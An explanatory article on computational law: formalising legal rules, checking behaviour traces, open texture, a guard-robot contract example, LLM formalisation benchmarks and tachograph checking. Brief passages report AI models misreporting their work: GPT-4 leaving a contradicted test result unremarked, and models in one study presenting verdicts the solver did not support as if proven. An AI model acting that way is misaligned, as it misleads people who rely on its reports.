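# Computational law for AI systems: what machine-readable legal rules can check and what they cannot enforce

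## What computational law is and how a machine is checked against a rule

Computational law is the automation of legal reasoning. People write legal rules in a form that a computer can execute, and the computer applies them to the facts of a case. The usual definition comes from Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford University and a founder of CodeX, its centre for legal informatics. His *What is Computational Law?* (CodeX, 2021) gives the field's main concern as compliance management, meaning computer systems for "assessing, facilitating, or enforcing compliance with rules and regulations". The rules can come from legislation, but also from an insurance contract, a company's travel policy or a game. A computational-law system has to reach an answer without a legal expert's help. A legal search engine such as Westlaw does not qualify, because it finds the document and leaves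 a lawyer to work out the answer.

Genesereth's essay *Computational Law: The Cop in the Backseat* gives the example of a company that forbids managers to share an office with the people they manage. A programmer writes this as two rules. The first defines two different people in the same office as officemates, and the second prohibits any arrangement in which X manages Y and X is an officemate of Y. Given that John manages Ken and both sit in office 22, a program derives first that they are officemates and then that the arrangement is illegal. A program can also use the rules to find a seating plan that complies, or to show that policies conflict. If every project has a manager and subordinates, and the company also wants everyone on a project to share an office, no seating plan complies.

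The field's clearest success so far is tax software. Millions of Americans use TurboTax each year to calculate what they owe and fill in the forms, and the program can cite the relevant part of the tax code on request. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, convincingly explains why this worked. The inputs and outputs are mostly numbers, the legal reasoning is mostly arithmetic, the facts are already in digital form, and each piece of evidence can be traced to a source document. Computers were better than people at this kind of work before anyone thought of it as law. Illegal outcomes still occur, but mostly because someone has manipulated how real-world events are sorted into accounting categories. If a taxpayer enters a family dinner as a business expense, the software will calculate correctly from the false entry.

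### Kinds of norm, and whether a command can be true

A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids something, or that defines what counts as what. Obligation, permission and prohibition are close relatives, and logicians usually take one of them as basic and define the others from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), an entry on the logic of such notions, starts from obligation. Writing OB p for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not", the definitions run:

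- p is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory: PE p = ¬OB ¬p
- p is impermissible when its opposite is obligatory: IM p = OB ¬p

Forbidding driving therefore means obliging the driver not to drive. Obligation behaves much like necessity in this scheme, except that people can violate obligations, whereas whatever is necessary is also true. We can't infer from "the driver must rest" whether the driver rested, so somebody has to check.

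Constitutive norms, by contrast, turn plain facts into legal ones, and obligations and permissions then attach to the legal facts. In Wiles's example, signing a contract makes a person an employee, and an employee may enter the office. Turning eighteen makes a person an adult, and an adult must pay taxes. Skipping the middle step and writing "whoever signed a contract may enter the office" gives the same result when the rule is written, but makes the rules harder to amend. If the legislature changes who counts as an employee, a programmer who kept the definition separate can edit one line instead of finding every rule that applies to employees.

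Jørgensen's dilemma, which the philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen posed in 1937, concerns whether reasoning with norms counts as logic. On the ordinary view, one sentence follows from others when it must be true if they are. But a command such as "close the door" is neither true nor false, and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) quotes the logician David Makinson, for whom it makes no sense to describe norms as true or false. If so, no norm could follow from another. Yet some plainly do. For example, if all drivers must rest on Sunday and Anna is a driver, then Anna must rest on Sunday.

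Philosophers have offered several ways out of the dilemma. One, used in input/output logic, is to drop truth values and treat a norm as a pair of conditions and consequences. Another is to distinguish creating a norm from reporting one. An earlier version of the Stanford entry gives the example of telling a motorist "you may park here for one hour". An official who says this can create the permission, while a passer-by who says it reports a permission that already exists, and the report is true or false. Checking for compliance needs only statements of the passer-by's sort. A computer can work out whether "Anna's record for Sunday conforms to the order to rest on Sunday" is true, even if the order itself has no truth value and the dilemma remains unsettled.

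### Checking a trace against a formula

The record is called a trace, and it lists what a system did in time order. Müller and Joosten (2023), in *Model-checking in the Foundations of Algorithmic Law*, take their example from European Regulation 561, which governs lorry drivers' hours. Each minute of a driver's time is recorded as one of three letters: d for driving, r for resting or w for other work. The trace dddwrr stands for three minutes of driving, one of other work and two of rest.

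The rule is written as a formula φ in a logical language and checked against K, the trace of the machine's behaviour. K ⊨ φ means that K satisfies φ, or in legal terms that the behaviour was lawful under this rule. Deciding by algorithm whether K satisfies φ is called model-checking.

Two invented rules show how it goes. Suppose a driving cap allows at most three minutes of driving in any six consecutive minutes. The trace dddwrr contains exactly three, so it passes. Suppose also that whenever driving stops, at least one of the next two minutes must be rest. In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, next, until or within a deadline, this reads

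G((d ∧ X ¬d) → X(r ∨ X r))

where G means "at every minute", X means "in the next minute", ∧ is "and", ∨ is "or" and the arrow is "if … then". The algorithm goes along the trace looking for a minute of driving with no driving after it. It finds one, minute three. Minute four is other work and minute five is rest, so the trace passes again. Had the rule demanded rest in the very next minute, the same six letters would have been a breach. A statute that required rest "promptly" would not tell the programmer which formula to write.

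Müller and Joosten distinguish three questions that people can ask once a rule is formal, and these questions match the three uses of the office rules above.

The first is whether a given trace is legal. The second is whether any trace can be legal, which they call consistency. This matters because a law that nobody can obey is a bad law. A consistency check can also show whether a certain kind of behaviour could ever be lawful, by adding a requirement for that behaviour to the rules and testing whether any trace still satisfies them. For example, no trace satisfies both the driving cap and a requirement of at least four minutes of driving in every six. The third is scheduling, the search for the best legal continuation of a trace. Müller and Joosten imagine a driver who wants to spend as much of the coming week as possible driving. In the toy example, a driver who has already produced dddwrr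 and has four minutes to plan can drive for three of them, for instance as dddr. Driving for all four would put four minutes of driving into the last six, exceeding the cap.

These questions differ greatly in how much computation they require. A computer could try all 729 possible traces of six minutes, but a week has 10,080 minutes, and the number of possible traces has 4,810 digits. Some methods avoid trying every trace, but the gap remains. For finite traces and ordinary temporal logic, the time needed to check one trace grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate with the length of the trace and formula. Checking consistency is PSPACE-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast in every case. Regulators mostly need the easier check, because they already have a record and want to know whether it complies.

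### Proof, monitoring and audit

Verification means showing that one trace of a system, or every possible trace, satisfies a specification, which is an exact statement of the allowed behaviour. A verifier can check the system before it runs, while it runs or afterwards.

Proof is done before the system runs and covers everything the system could do. This is the traditional work of software verification. In the standard method that Müller and Joosten describe, engineers model the system as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and permitted steps between them. They build a second automaton that accepts exactly the traces that break the rule. An algorithm then searches for a trace that both automata accept. Any such trace is a concrete example of how the system can break the rule. If there is none, the system as modelled cannot break it.

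In live monitoring, a program called a monitor reads the trace while the system runs and reports violations. Because the trace is unfinished, the monitor can't always reach a verdict immediately. After dddd, the driver has broken the driving cap, and nothing the driver does later can change that. After dddw, the rule about rest is neither kept nor broken, and the monitor has to wait one more minute for a verdict. (A separate theory addresses whether a monitor could also enforce a given rule.) An audit runs the check after the trace is complete. It can use better data and more computing time than a monitor, but it finds violations too late to stop them.

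Proof requires access to the system's internals, or at least to a model of them that there is good reason to trust. This is a severe demand for a large neural network, whose weights describe it completely but are far too numerous to search in this way. Monitoring and audit require only the system's outward acts. Wiles bases the case for governing AI by computational law on this point, arguing that the rules can be used to specify and check what a machine does regardless of who built it or how it works inside.

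The black-box approach also has limits. A clean audit covers only the period of the record and guarantees nothing about later behavior. It also requires trust in the translation of the law into a formal language, the checking software, and the data. Müller and Joosten name all three, and any of them may be wrong even when the verdict looks clear-cut. A trace records only what its alphabet has letters for, so no sequence of d, r and w can show that the driver was drunk. Laws that depend on a state of mind are even harder to check. Genesereth mentions the British Nationality Act, where some conditions depend on whether the Secretary of State "is satisfied that" something is so. He thinks logicians have largely solved the problem of writing such conditions down, but that does not make them observable. A rule that forbids an AI system to deceive users *intentionally* would run into the same difficulty,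 since the intention would be inside the black box.

### Why there is no general checker

Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, implies that no single program can decide in advance, for every other program, whether it will obey a rule. More generally, no algorithm can correctly answer, for every program, a question about what that program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. The theorem applies only to questions about behaviour, so counting the lines in a program is still easy.

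No checker can determine, for every control program, whether it would ever make a lorry break the driving cap. To see why, take any program P and write a control program that keeps the lorry parked while it runs P and, if P finishes, drives for four minutes without a pause. This control program breaks the cap exactly when P finishes, so a checker that worked for every control program could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

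The theorem concerns all programs at once, so engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote with the proof in mind. It also does not limit the audit of a finished trace. A trace of six letters, or of 10,080, is fixed data, so checking it does not require predicting what a program might do next.

If a drafter could use any program as a "rule", running the rule on the trace might never end, so the language for rules has to be restricted. Wiles compares this to type checkers, which can catch certain errors before a program runs because programming languages limit what a programmer may write. How much a drafter gives up depends on the restriction. Müller and Joosten's survey includes metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to temporal logic. If time is continuous, no algorithm can decide in general whether a modelled system satisfies its formulas.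 An algorithm does exist if the logic excludes formulas that require an event at one exact instant. A drafter could then still write "within two minutes" but not "exactly two minutes later", which seems a small loss for most regulations.

### Open texture

The most serious objection to computational law concerns how the letters get into the trace, which we have so far taken for granted. The standard example comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart held that general words have a core of settled meaning and around it a penumbra of debatable cases. Deduction cannot supply the answer in the penumbra, because the facts do not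 come labelled. Somebody has to decide whether the word applies and take responsibility for the decision.

Hart later called this feature the open texture of law. His chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argues that better drafting cannot remove it. Lawmakers do not know every combination of circumstances the future will bring, so they have not fully settled what they want. Whoever banned cars from the park chose quiet over driving, but did not choose between quiet and the pleasure of children in electric toy cars, because that case had not come up. Fixing the definition of "vehicle" in advance would decide such cases without having considered them. Hart wrote that rules could be applied mechanically in a world with a finite number of features, if all the features and every way they could combine were known. The tachograph's three-letter alphabet creates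 a small world of that kind, but a person or a sensor must still decide which letter to assign to each minute.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that even cases in Hart's core could be doubtful. Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, so it belongs to Hart's core, but it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles was meant to cover it. If Fuller was right, a formalisation (the translation of a legal text into a formal language) can go wrong even when every word clearly applies, and a programmer who flags only borderline cases for human review would miss a case like this.

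The usual reply is to accept this objection and limit what is formalised. Genesereth suggests either leaving terms like "vehicle" to the judgement of the person who enters the data, or avoiding areas of law where such terms are common. Wiles's goal is to formalise the law that can be formalised and ought to be executable, which includes tax, financial regulation, data protection and the operation of machines, but excludes constitutional interpretation. Courts would still interpret "reasonable" and "good faith", since these terms are deliberately vague.

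Hart gives this reply some support. In the same chapter, he accepts that fixed rules work well over wide areas of conduct, including those where it matters little what the rule is as long as everyone can recognise it, such as which side of the road to drive on. He also describes how legislatures set a vague standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and leave a specialist body to spell out what it means for each industry. The resulting rules are much easier to formalise than the original statute.

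Genesereth (2021), in *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, also defends legal rules as code by comparing them to Newton's mechanics, which is strictly speaking false but close enough that people use it nearly all the time, keeping special methods for the rare cases where it fails. Coded rules could work the same way, with courts handling the exceptions. The comparison is only partly persuasive, because physicists know in advance where Newton's laws break down, such as at very high speeds, whereas Hart argues that lawmakers do not know where the odd cases will arise. The advice to let a human judge the vague terms also fits tax software better than it fits a robot, since the taxpayer is at the keyboard to decide what counts as a business expense. An autonomous machine in the park has to classify the object in front of it by itself, so unless its designers have arranged for it to stop and ask, the hard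 legal question is settled by the output of an image classifier.

### Specification, verification and enforcement

Genesereth's definition of computational law includes assessing, facilitating and enforcing compliance, but a system that can assess compliance can't necessarily enforce it. Writing the driving cap as a formula is specification, and finding that dddd breaks it is verification, but neither stops the lorry. Enforcement makes compliance happen by preventing a breach, forcing an act or penalising disobedience. It has to come from outside the logic, through something like a fine, a lost licence or an engine that will not start. Wiles acknowledges this, writing that formalisation "does not make anyone follow" the rules.

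Stating a rule exactly, checking conduct against it and enforcing it are separate tasks, and success at one is no evidence of success at the others. A regulator may have an exact rule and a reliable check but no power over the offender. An agency may have ample power but a formula that misstates the law, in which case accurate checking makes matters worse by applying the mistake to everyone. Genesereth's image of a policeman in the back seat shows how the same rule and check can operate with or without enforcement. A friendly policeman only tells the driver the speed limit, and a computer in the dashboard can do the same by displaying it. If the computer has an internet connection, it can use the same limit and the same comparison with the speedometer to report every breach to the licensing authority, which then bills the driver.

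## A guard-dog robot whose contract is executable code

Fluffy is an imaginary guard-dog robot whose contract is a computer program. Wiles devised it to show that legal rules can go directly into the software of the machine they govern. The program runs in Wolfram Language, which can manipulate symbols as well as numbers. Wiles's paper also implements Reified Input/Output Logic, the formalism behind DAPRECO, a large formalisation of European data protection law. The logic shows what a legal formalism must handle, although Fluffy's own rules use very little of it.

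### Norms as pairs

In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x a conclusion. If (owns a car, has insurance) is on the list of obligations, car owners must have insurance. Permissions and constitutive norms are pairs of the same form, kept on separate lists. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) describes the basic computing task as finding the obligations in force, written out(N, A), given a set of norms N and a set of facts A. A simple version of this is easy to program in Wolfram Language because it already has rewrite rules of the form a -> x, which replace a with x. A programmer can store a body of law as a list of such rules and apply it to the facts of a case.

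Axioms allow the program to derive new pairs from old ones. The main ones in Wiles's implementation are:

- Strengthening the input: from (a, x), derive (b, x) if b implies a. If adults must pay taxes, adults who keep a dog must pay taxes.
- Weakening the output: from (a, x), derive (a, y) if x implies y. If adults must file a return and pay taxes, they must pay taxes.
- Conjunction of output: from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x ∧ y). If car owners must have insurance and must have a number plate, they must have both.
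- Disjunction of input: from (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a ∨ b, x). If students get a discount and pensioners get a discount, anyone who is a student or a pensioner gets one.
- Identity: for any a, derive (a, a).

Identity is useful in law because it lets a conclusion carry along the facts that led to it. Similarly, Wiles avoids disjunction because merging the two discount rules would leave no way to tell from the result whether a customer qualified as a student or as a pensioner.

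The code's functions for strengthening and weakening insert whatever new condition or conclusion the programmer supplies, without checking that the required implication holds. A careless programmer could turn "adults must pay taxes" into "dogs must pay taxes" without getting an error message.

Another axiom, cumulative transitivity, derives (a, y) from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y). Wiles shows how this can go wrong. Suppose you should work out every day, and if you work out every day you should eat plenty. With ⊤ standing for "in any circumstances", these norms are (⊤, work out) and (work out, eat plenty), and the axiom gives (⊤, eat plenty). The derivation drops the condition that you work out, so even someone who never does now has a duty to eat plenty.

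The repair is to keep the intermediate step in the conclusion. Aggregative cumulative transitivity derives (a, x ∧ y) instead of (a, y), so you should work out and eat plenty. However, this only helps if the logic also drops or restricts output weakening. "Work out and eat plenty" implies "eat plenty", so a single use of weakening brings the paradox back. Wiles mentions that weakening aggravates the problem, but the implementation offers both functions and doesn't prevent a programmer from combining them.

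### Events as objects

Legal rules also concern how people act and by when, and some duties depend on other people's duties. Reification handles this by treating an event or state as an object that further statements can describe. In Wiles's code for "Alice voluntarily gives a book to Bob", the transfer is one object, Transfer["Alice", "Book", "Bob"], and Voluntary[...] is a statement about that object. Another statement could specify the date. A separate operator, RexistAtTime, states that the event really exists at a given time. Without it, the code describes a transfer but does not assert that it took place, so a program can reason about a transfer that Alice ought to make and has not made.

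Obligations can also be objects. *Compliance checking in reified IO logic via SHACL* (2021) gives the example of a manager whose secretary must note down any meeting the manager has to attend. Alongside the manager's obligation, the programmer adds a constitutive rule that turns the fact that the manager is obligated into an object, which the secretary's norm takes as input.

This precision makes the formulas very hard to write. One example sentence requires people to leave the room if they are blond or not wearing a tie. Its full formalisation has eight variables, including one for the state of being blond and another for the act of leaving. Wiles expects, probably correctly, that no lawyer will ever write such a formula.

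### Fluffy's contract

In Wiles's story, a customer buys Fluffy, a guard-dog robot, from Fluffy Corp, which AI runs without any people. The contract has three sentences. Fluffy must stop a person who gets within 100 metres of the home at night, or else the company receives a poor rating. Fluffy must stay within 200 metres of the home. Fluffy may use its taser.

The program has a rule for each sentence. The stopping rule takes a person's distance from the home and the time of day. If the distance is at most 100 metres and it is night, the rule returns an obligation to stop the person; otherwise, it returns "no obligation". The boundary rule takes Fluffy's own distance and returns an obligation to stay within 200 metres, or a violation if Fluffy is already further away. The taser rule returns a permission if a certain condition holds and "no permission" otherwise. Standard deontic logic permits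 whatever is not forbidden, but Wiles reverses this for the taser, arguing that a machine that may look for loopholes should need express permission.

Wiles tried the rules on five situations:

| Situation | Output |
|---|---|
| Night, person at 80 m | Must stop the person; must stay within 200 m; may use taser |
| Night, person at 150 m | No obligation to stop; must stay within 200 m; no permission to use taser |
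| Day, person at 150 m | No obligation to stop; must stay within 200 m; no permission to use taser |
| Fluffy at 250 m | Violation of the 200 m limit |
| Taser condition met | May use taser |

These are the outputs Wiles wanted. The original tests nevertheless reported failures, because they required every rule in a scenario to return the same conclusion. That mistake was easy to notice and fix. The tests still have a more worrying flaw, which is that no scenario puts a person close to the house in daylight. In the only daytime case, the person is 150 metres away, too far to trigger the rule at any hour. A programmer could therefore delete the night condition without changing any of the five outputs, and the robot would then stop a postman who came to the house at noon.

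Wiles argues that the rules Fluffy runs *are* the contract, so no developer has to approximate a legal text in code. That isn't quite right, even in this small example. The English contract permits the taser outright, whereas the code permits it only under a condition that neither version defines. In the tests, the programmer types in "true" or "false" for that condition. The code also omits the poor rating, which is the only penalty in the contract. The rules are ordinary if-then-else statements, not norm pairs, so the axioms do not apply to them. If the program is the real contract, a customer who read only the English has agreed to slightly different terms from the ones they read.

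### What the audit record contains

Every run of the rules produces expressions such as Obligation[Fluffy, "Stop", "Person"], which an auditor can read without much training. These expressions contain only the conclusion, although Wiles describes the record as also showing which rules fired and on what facts. The 80 metres and the time of day are inputs that do not reappear in the output, so the robot's maker would have to log them separately. If the rules had been pairs, the identity axiom could have included these inputs in the output.

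The record also tracks Fluffy's duties rather than its conduct. If Fluffy tases someone, an auditor can look up whether the taser rule had returned a permission at the time, but would need a separate trace of Fluffy's actions to know that Fluffy fired the taser. The stopping rule has no output for failure, so if an intruder walked past an idle Fluffy into the house, the program would keep returning the obligation to stop him. Only the boundary rule reports a breach. Fluffy's program is therefore mainly a specification, with a verifier for one duty and no enforcement. Wiles would build enforcement from control over energy and information, and from incentives.

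Fluffy's rules do support Wiles's point that a contract can ignore how a machine works inside. Their inputs are distances, a time of day and the taser condition. They would return the same outputs whether Fluffy was a neural network, a hand-written program or a remote-controlled toy, so the manufacturer could replace the control system without changing the contract.

The rules still depend on the sensors. In the demonstration, a face-detection function detected the person on a webcam. If Fluffy's own camera supplies the facts and fails to recognise a masked burglar as a person, the program derives no duty to stop him and the record shows no breach. To catch this, an auditor would need a second source of facts, such as the customer's security camera.

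### What the contract leaves open

Wiles admits that "stop a person" is ambiguous, since it could mean barking at the intruder, blocking the way or knocking him down. The program passes only the word "Stop" to Fluffy's control system, which determines the response. The contract therefore specifies the distance to the metre but leaves the amount of force, which a court would care about most, to the control system, the part of the robot nobody can inspect.

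The program also applies the rules to one moment at a time. If a person is 80 metres away at one moment and 120 metres away the next, the program returns an obligation and then no obligation. An auditor cannot tell from these outputs whether Fluffy chased the person off or the person wandered away. A real robot would need to update its facts continuously, and the duty to stop someone would need a deadline, which temporal logic can express. Wiles's implementation has operators for time, but the only reference to time in Fluffy's rules is the label "Night".

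The program also doesn't resolve conflicts between duties. Suppose a burglar comes within 100 metres at night and then runs off, and is now 250 metres from the home. In ordinary English he is still "a person who gets within 100 meters", so Fluffy must stop him, but must also stay inside a boundary that the burglar has already crossed. The code avoids this conflict only because the duty to stop him lapses at 101 metres, which may not be what the customer wanted. Other formalisms handle such cases by ranking rules. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses a logic with a "superiority relation", which determines which rule prevails when two applicable rules conflict. With such a logic, Fluffy's programmer could rank the duty to stay inside the boundary above the duty to stop the burglar.

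Duties that arise from a breach are harder to handle. Wiles adapts a well-known example in which a cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. If the owner breaches the rule by getting a dog, the sensible conclusion is that they should put up a fence and a sign. But the ban on fences still applies, so simple input/output logic yields both a duty to have a fence and a duty not to have one. Logicians have developed methods for this kind of reasoning, but Wiles says the implementation does not include them. Fluffy's contract also lacks a duty that follows from a breach. Once the robot is 250 metres from home, the program reports a violation, but no rule requires Fluffy to go back.

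### GPT-4 as a translator of law

Formalising law by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports from large projects that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. Wiles therefore tested whether GPT-4 (11 January 2024 version) could translate English legal statements into Reified Input/Output Logic. The test covered four statements in one long session, with no repeated trials and Wiles as the only judge. GPT-4 had already helped write the implementation in that session, so the framework was in its context. Wiles also let it revise any answer that seemed wrong.

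One of the statements was a slightly more general version of the rule about the manager and the secretary: if a manager is obliged to do something, the secretary must write it in the manager's agenda. Wiles accepted GPT-4's third attempt. The code starts with a list of managers' duties: attend meetings, review reports and conduct evaluations. A function is then supposed to check whether a given manager has to perform a given action, but it only looks for the action on the list and ignores the manager's name. GPT-4 also defined a function for identifying managers but never used it.

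GPT-4 wrote three tests for this code and noted the expected result beside each. In the last one, Dave reviews reports and Laura is the secretary. GPT-4 noted that Laura should have no obligation, because Dave is not a manager, but the code returned an obligation for Laura to write it down. Both results were on the screen, but GPT-4 did not point out the contradiction, and Wiles discovered it only while preparing the paper. A correct translation would have represented each manager's obligation as an object with an owner, as reification allows, so that Dave's activities could not create work for Laura.

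This is a silent semantic error, in which the formalisation runs and looks right but encodes a different rule. Wiles later found two more among the four accepted translations. The code for the rule about ties and blond hair required everyone to leave the room, including Alice, who was wearing a tie and was not blond. Another rule required satellites to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station, but GPT-4's code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station counted as zero kilometres away. The fourth translation, of "every man is obliged to run", worked, although entering anyone's name classed them as a man.

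Four statements and one judge are too few to show how often such errors happen, but they do happen, and a motivated reader can miss them. The model dates from January 2024, so its performance is no guide to what language models can do now.

### Newer models and how researchers catch their errors

Larger tests have since confirmed that programs which run but give wrong answers are common. In one of them, *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) had models translate statutes and case facts into Prolog, a logic programming language, across 6,232 tasks on tax, baggage fees, immigration and housing. The best score on the hardest tax calculations was 44.4%, from OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long overtaken.

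By October 2026, the best model could formalise tax forms almost perfectly. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, whose authors include Genesereth, had models turn American tax forms and their official instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language that also supports computer-checked proofs. Each cell of a form became a separate function. The researchers then ran the program on worked tax returns and let the model repair it, either by debugging the program as a whole or by rewriting only the cells that came out wrong. For the final score they used different returns, which accountants had written and the models had not seen. The results for tax year 2025 give the share of returns with every cell correct:

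| Model | One pass | Whole-program debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 got only 66% of the returns right when asked to work them out directly, with web search but without writing a program, so formalising the rules first clearly helped. Repair helped most models in this table, but on the 2024 forms GPT-6 scored 100% in one pass and only 86.3% after whole-program debugging. A single mistake can also make many returns wrong. GPT-5.5 got 91.4% of the 2024 cells right after cell-by-cell repair but only 35.3% of the returns, mainly because it had mistranslated the line that calculates the refund.

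Even a perfect score leaves some of the program untested. The accountants' returns exercised about 73% of its branches, and the rest never ran, much like the night condition in Fluffy's contract. Han and colleagues therefore also checked 50 randomly chosen cells from Claude Opus 5.5's program. They used an AI coding agent to compare each cell with reference code and either prove that the two always agree or find an input on which they differ. The agent proved 43 equivalent. The model had made errors in six of the other seven. In the last one, the model was right and the reference code wrongly gave qualifying widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions.

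Tax forms are among the easiest legal texts to translate into code, because they set out one calculation at a time for ordinary taxpayers and worked examples exist. Most statutes have no reference version to test a translation against, so researchers compare translations with each other.

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translated Virginia's driving laws into temporal logic. It used two models at two settings each, which gave four formulas for every section of the law. The four had the same meaning for only 25% of the sections, which average 273 words, compared with 86.7% for a set of robot instructions averaging nine words. The system then searched for traces (sequences of events) that one formula allows and another forbids. It asked a language model which verdict fitted the law, because one concrete sequence is easier to judge than a long formula. The formulas were revised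 until they settled. Human raters then looked at one violating trace for each of 106 formulas and agreed in 89 cases that it would break the law. This check can show that a formula is wrong, but a formula that passes may still be wrong about other traces.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) used language models to translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, back into English and then into logic again. A solver, a program that determines whether formulas can be true together, checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. They were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Targeted repair raised the range to 78.9% to 85.7%, and the rate exceeded 90% when Claude diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations.

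The method cannot detect a condition that the first translation drops, because the English version will lack it too and the second translation will agree with the first. In a small check of 25 rules, a human annotator judged 13 of the 14 formalisations that passed to be faithful, but also 8 of the 11 that failed. A disagreement between the translations therefore justifies a second look but doesn't prove an error.

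Some errors come from what a legal text leaves unstated. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if a statement followed from a clause in a real non-disclosure agreement, contradicted it or did neither. For example, one clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed. This rules out using the information for purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, and the clause does not say whether it does. When a solver worked from the models' translations, accuracy ranged from 42.1% to 74.5%, while always answering "neither" would have scored 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83% when it gave the verdict on its own formulas instead of using the solver. However, all five models sometimes skipped the formal reasoning and reported verdicts that the solver did not support,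 which a reader would take for logical proofs.

A solver also cannot detect that a formula represents the wrong legal idea. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent draft formal versions of European data protection rules and four others score them for realism, form, logic and law. Drafts that averaged above 70 out of 100 went on to human reviewers. The models handled rules with explicit triggers well. They did badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that people breach by doing nothing, and they confused procedural safeguards with the rights themselves. Most of these failures came from the choice of how to represent the law, not from faulty logic. Averaging the scores therefore seems unwise. A draft that scored 100 on realism, form and logic but zero on law would average 75 and pass,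 which makes the human review essential.

Humans do not agree on the right translation either. In Horner and colleagues' test on an Australian telecommunications code, a version of GPT-4o with extra training wrote 45 rules, 36 of which matched one of the 52 in an expert's version. Some of the mismatches were defensible readings that the expert had left out. Horner and colleagues also describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules had the same meaning, rising to between 26% and 53% after the coders agreed on a common vocabulary. Horner and colleagues point out that only courts give authoritative interpretations, and only of provisions that people litigate.

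## Lorry drivers' hours and the digital tachograph

Fluffy's contract is a demonstration, but software already judges lorry drivers every day. EU Regulation 561/2006 limits how long drivers of lorries and coaches may drive and sets the rest they must take, mainly for the sake of road safety. Its main limits are:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Continuous driving | 4.5 hours, then a break of 45 minutes (or one of 15 minutes followed later by one of 30) |
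| Daily driving | 9 hours, or 10 hours up to twice a week |
| Weekly driving | 56 hours, and 90 hours over two consecutive weeks |
| Daily rest | 11 hours, or 9 hours up to three times between weekly rests |
| Weekly rest | 45 hours, or as little as 24 if the driver makes up the difference later |

The evidence comes from the tachograph, a device in the vehicle that records its movement and the driver's activity. A digital tachograph records these second by second, and a further regulation, 2016/799, sets out how to convert the seconds into minutes of driving, rest or other work. When police stop a lorry, they load the record into a program, which reports any breaches.

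A two-month record of 61 days covers 87,840 minutes. If each minute were written as one letter, reading the record aloud at one letter a second would take more than 24 hours. The reader would also have to apply all the limits at once, since the same night's sleep can matter for the daily rest, the weekly rest and rest owed from three weeks earlier. Müller and Joosten conclude that nobody can judge such a record without an algorithm.

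### Why the usual logics fall short

Several companies sell checkers written for this one regulation. Müller and Joosten want a general checker that takes any law about sequences of activities as input, so that nobody has to write and validate a new program after every reform. This requires a formal language that can express the law, keeps it short enough to read, and allows fast checking.

*The Second Order Traffic Fine* (de Almeida Borges, Conejero Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) showed how to formalise even the most awkward articles of the drivers' hours regulation in monadic second-order logic. Formulas in this logic can refer to sets of moments as well as single moments, so they can require, for example, that some set of rest minutes makes up for a short weekly rest. The logician Julius Richard Büchi proved that an algorithm can convert every such formula into a finite automaton that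 accepts exactly the lawful records and checks each one in a single pass. However, the size of the automaton can grow faster with the length of the formula than any tower of exponents of fixed height (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on).

Plain linear temporal logic is much faster to check but has no way to count. The direct translation of the weekly limit of 56 hours' driving therefore lists every way of arranging at most 3,360 minutes of driving among the week's 10,080 minutes, and requires the record to match one of them. Müller and Joosten calculate that the list has more than 10^2784 entries. More compact formulas exist, but they are still far too long for a lawyer to check. Metric temporal logic can require an event within 56 hours, but its standard versions cannot limit total driving time across separate stretches.

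### Stopwatch automata

Müller and Joosten's solution is the stopwatch automaton. It has a fixed set of states, each labelled with a letter, such as *drive* (d) or *break* (r), and a set of stopwatches. Each stopwatch runs in some states, pauses in the others and has a maximum reading. A move between states can have a guard, which is a condition on the stopwatches, and an action, such as resetting one of them. The automaton accepts a record if it can read the whole record and finish in an accepting state.

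The automaton needs two stopwatches and a switch to check the rule on breaks. The first stopwatch runs while the driver drives, and the automaton can leave the *drive* state only if this stopwatch shows at most 270 minutes. The second times the current break. A break of at least 45 minutes resets the driving stopwatch. A break of 15 to 44 minutes does not reset it but turns on the switch, after which a break of 30 minutes is enough for a reset.

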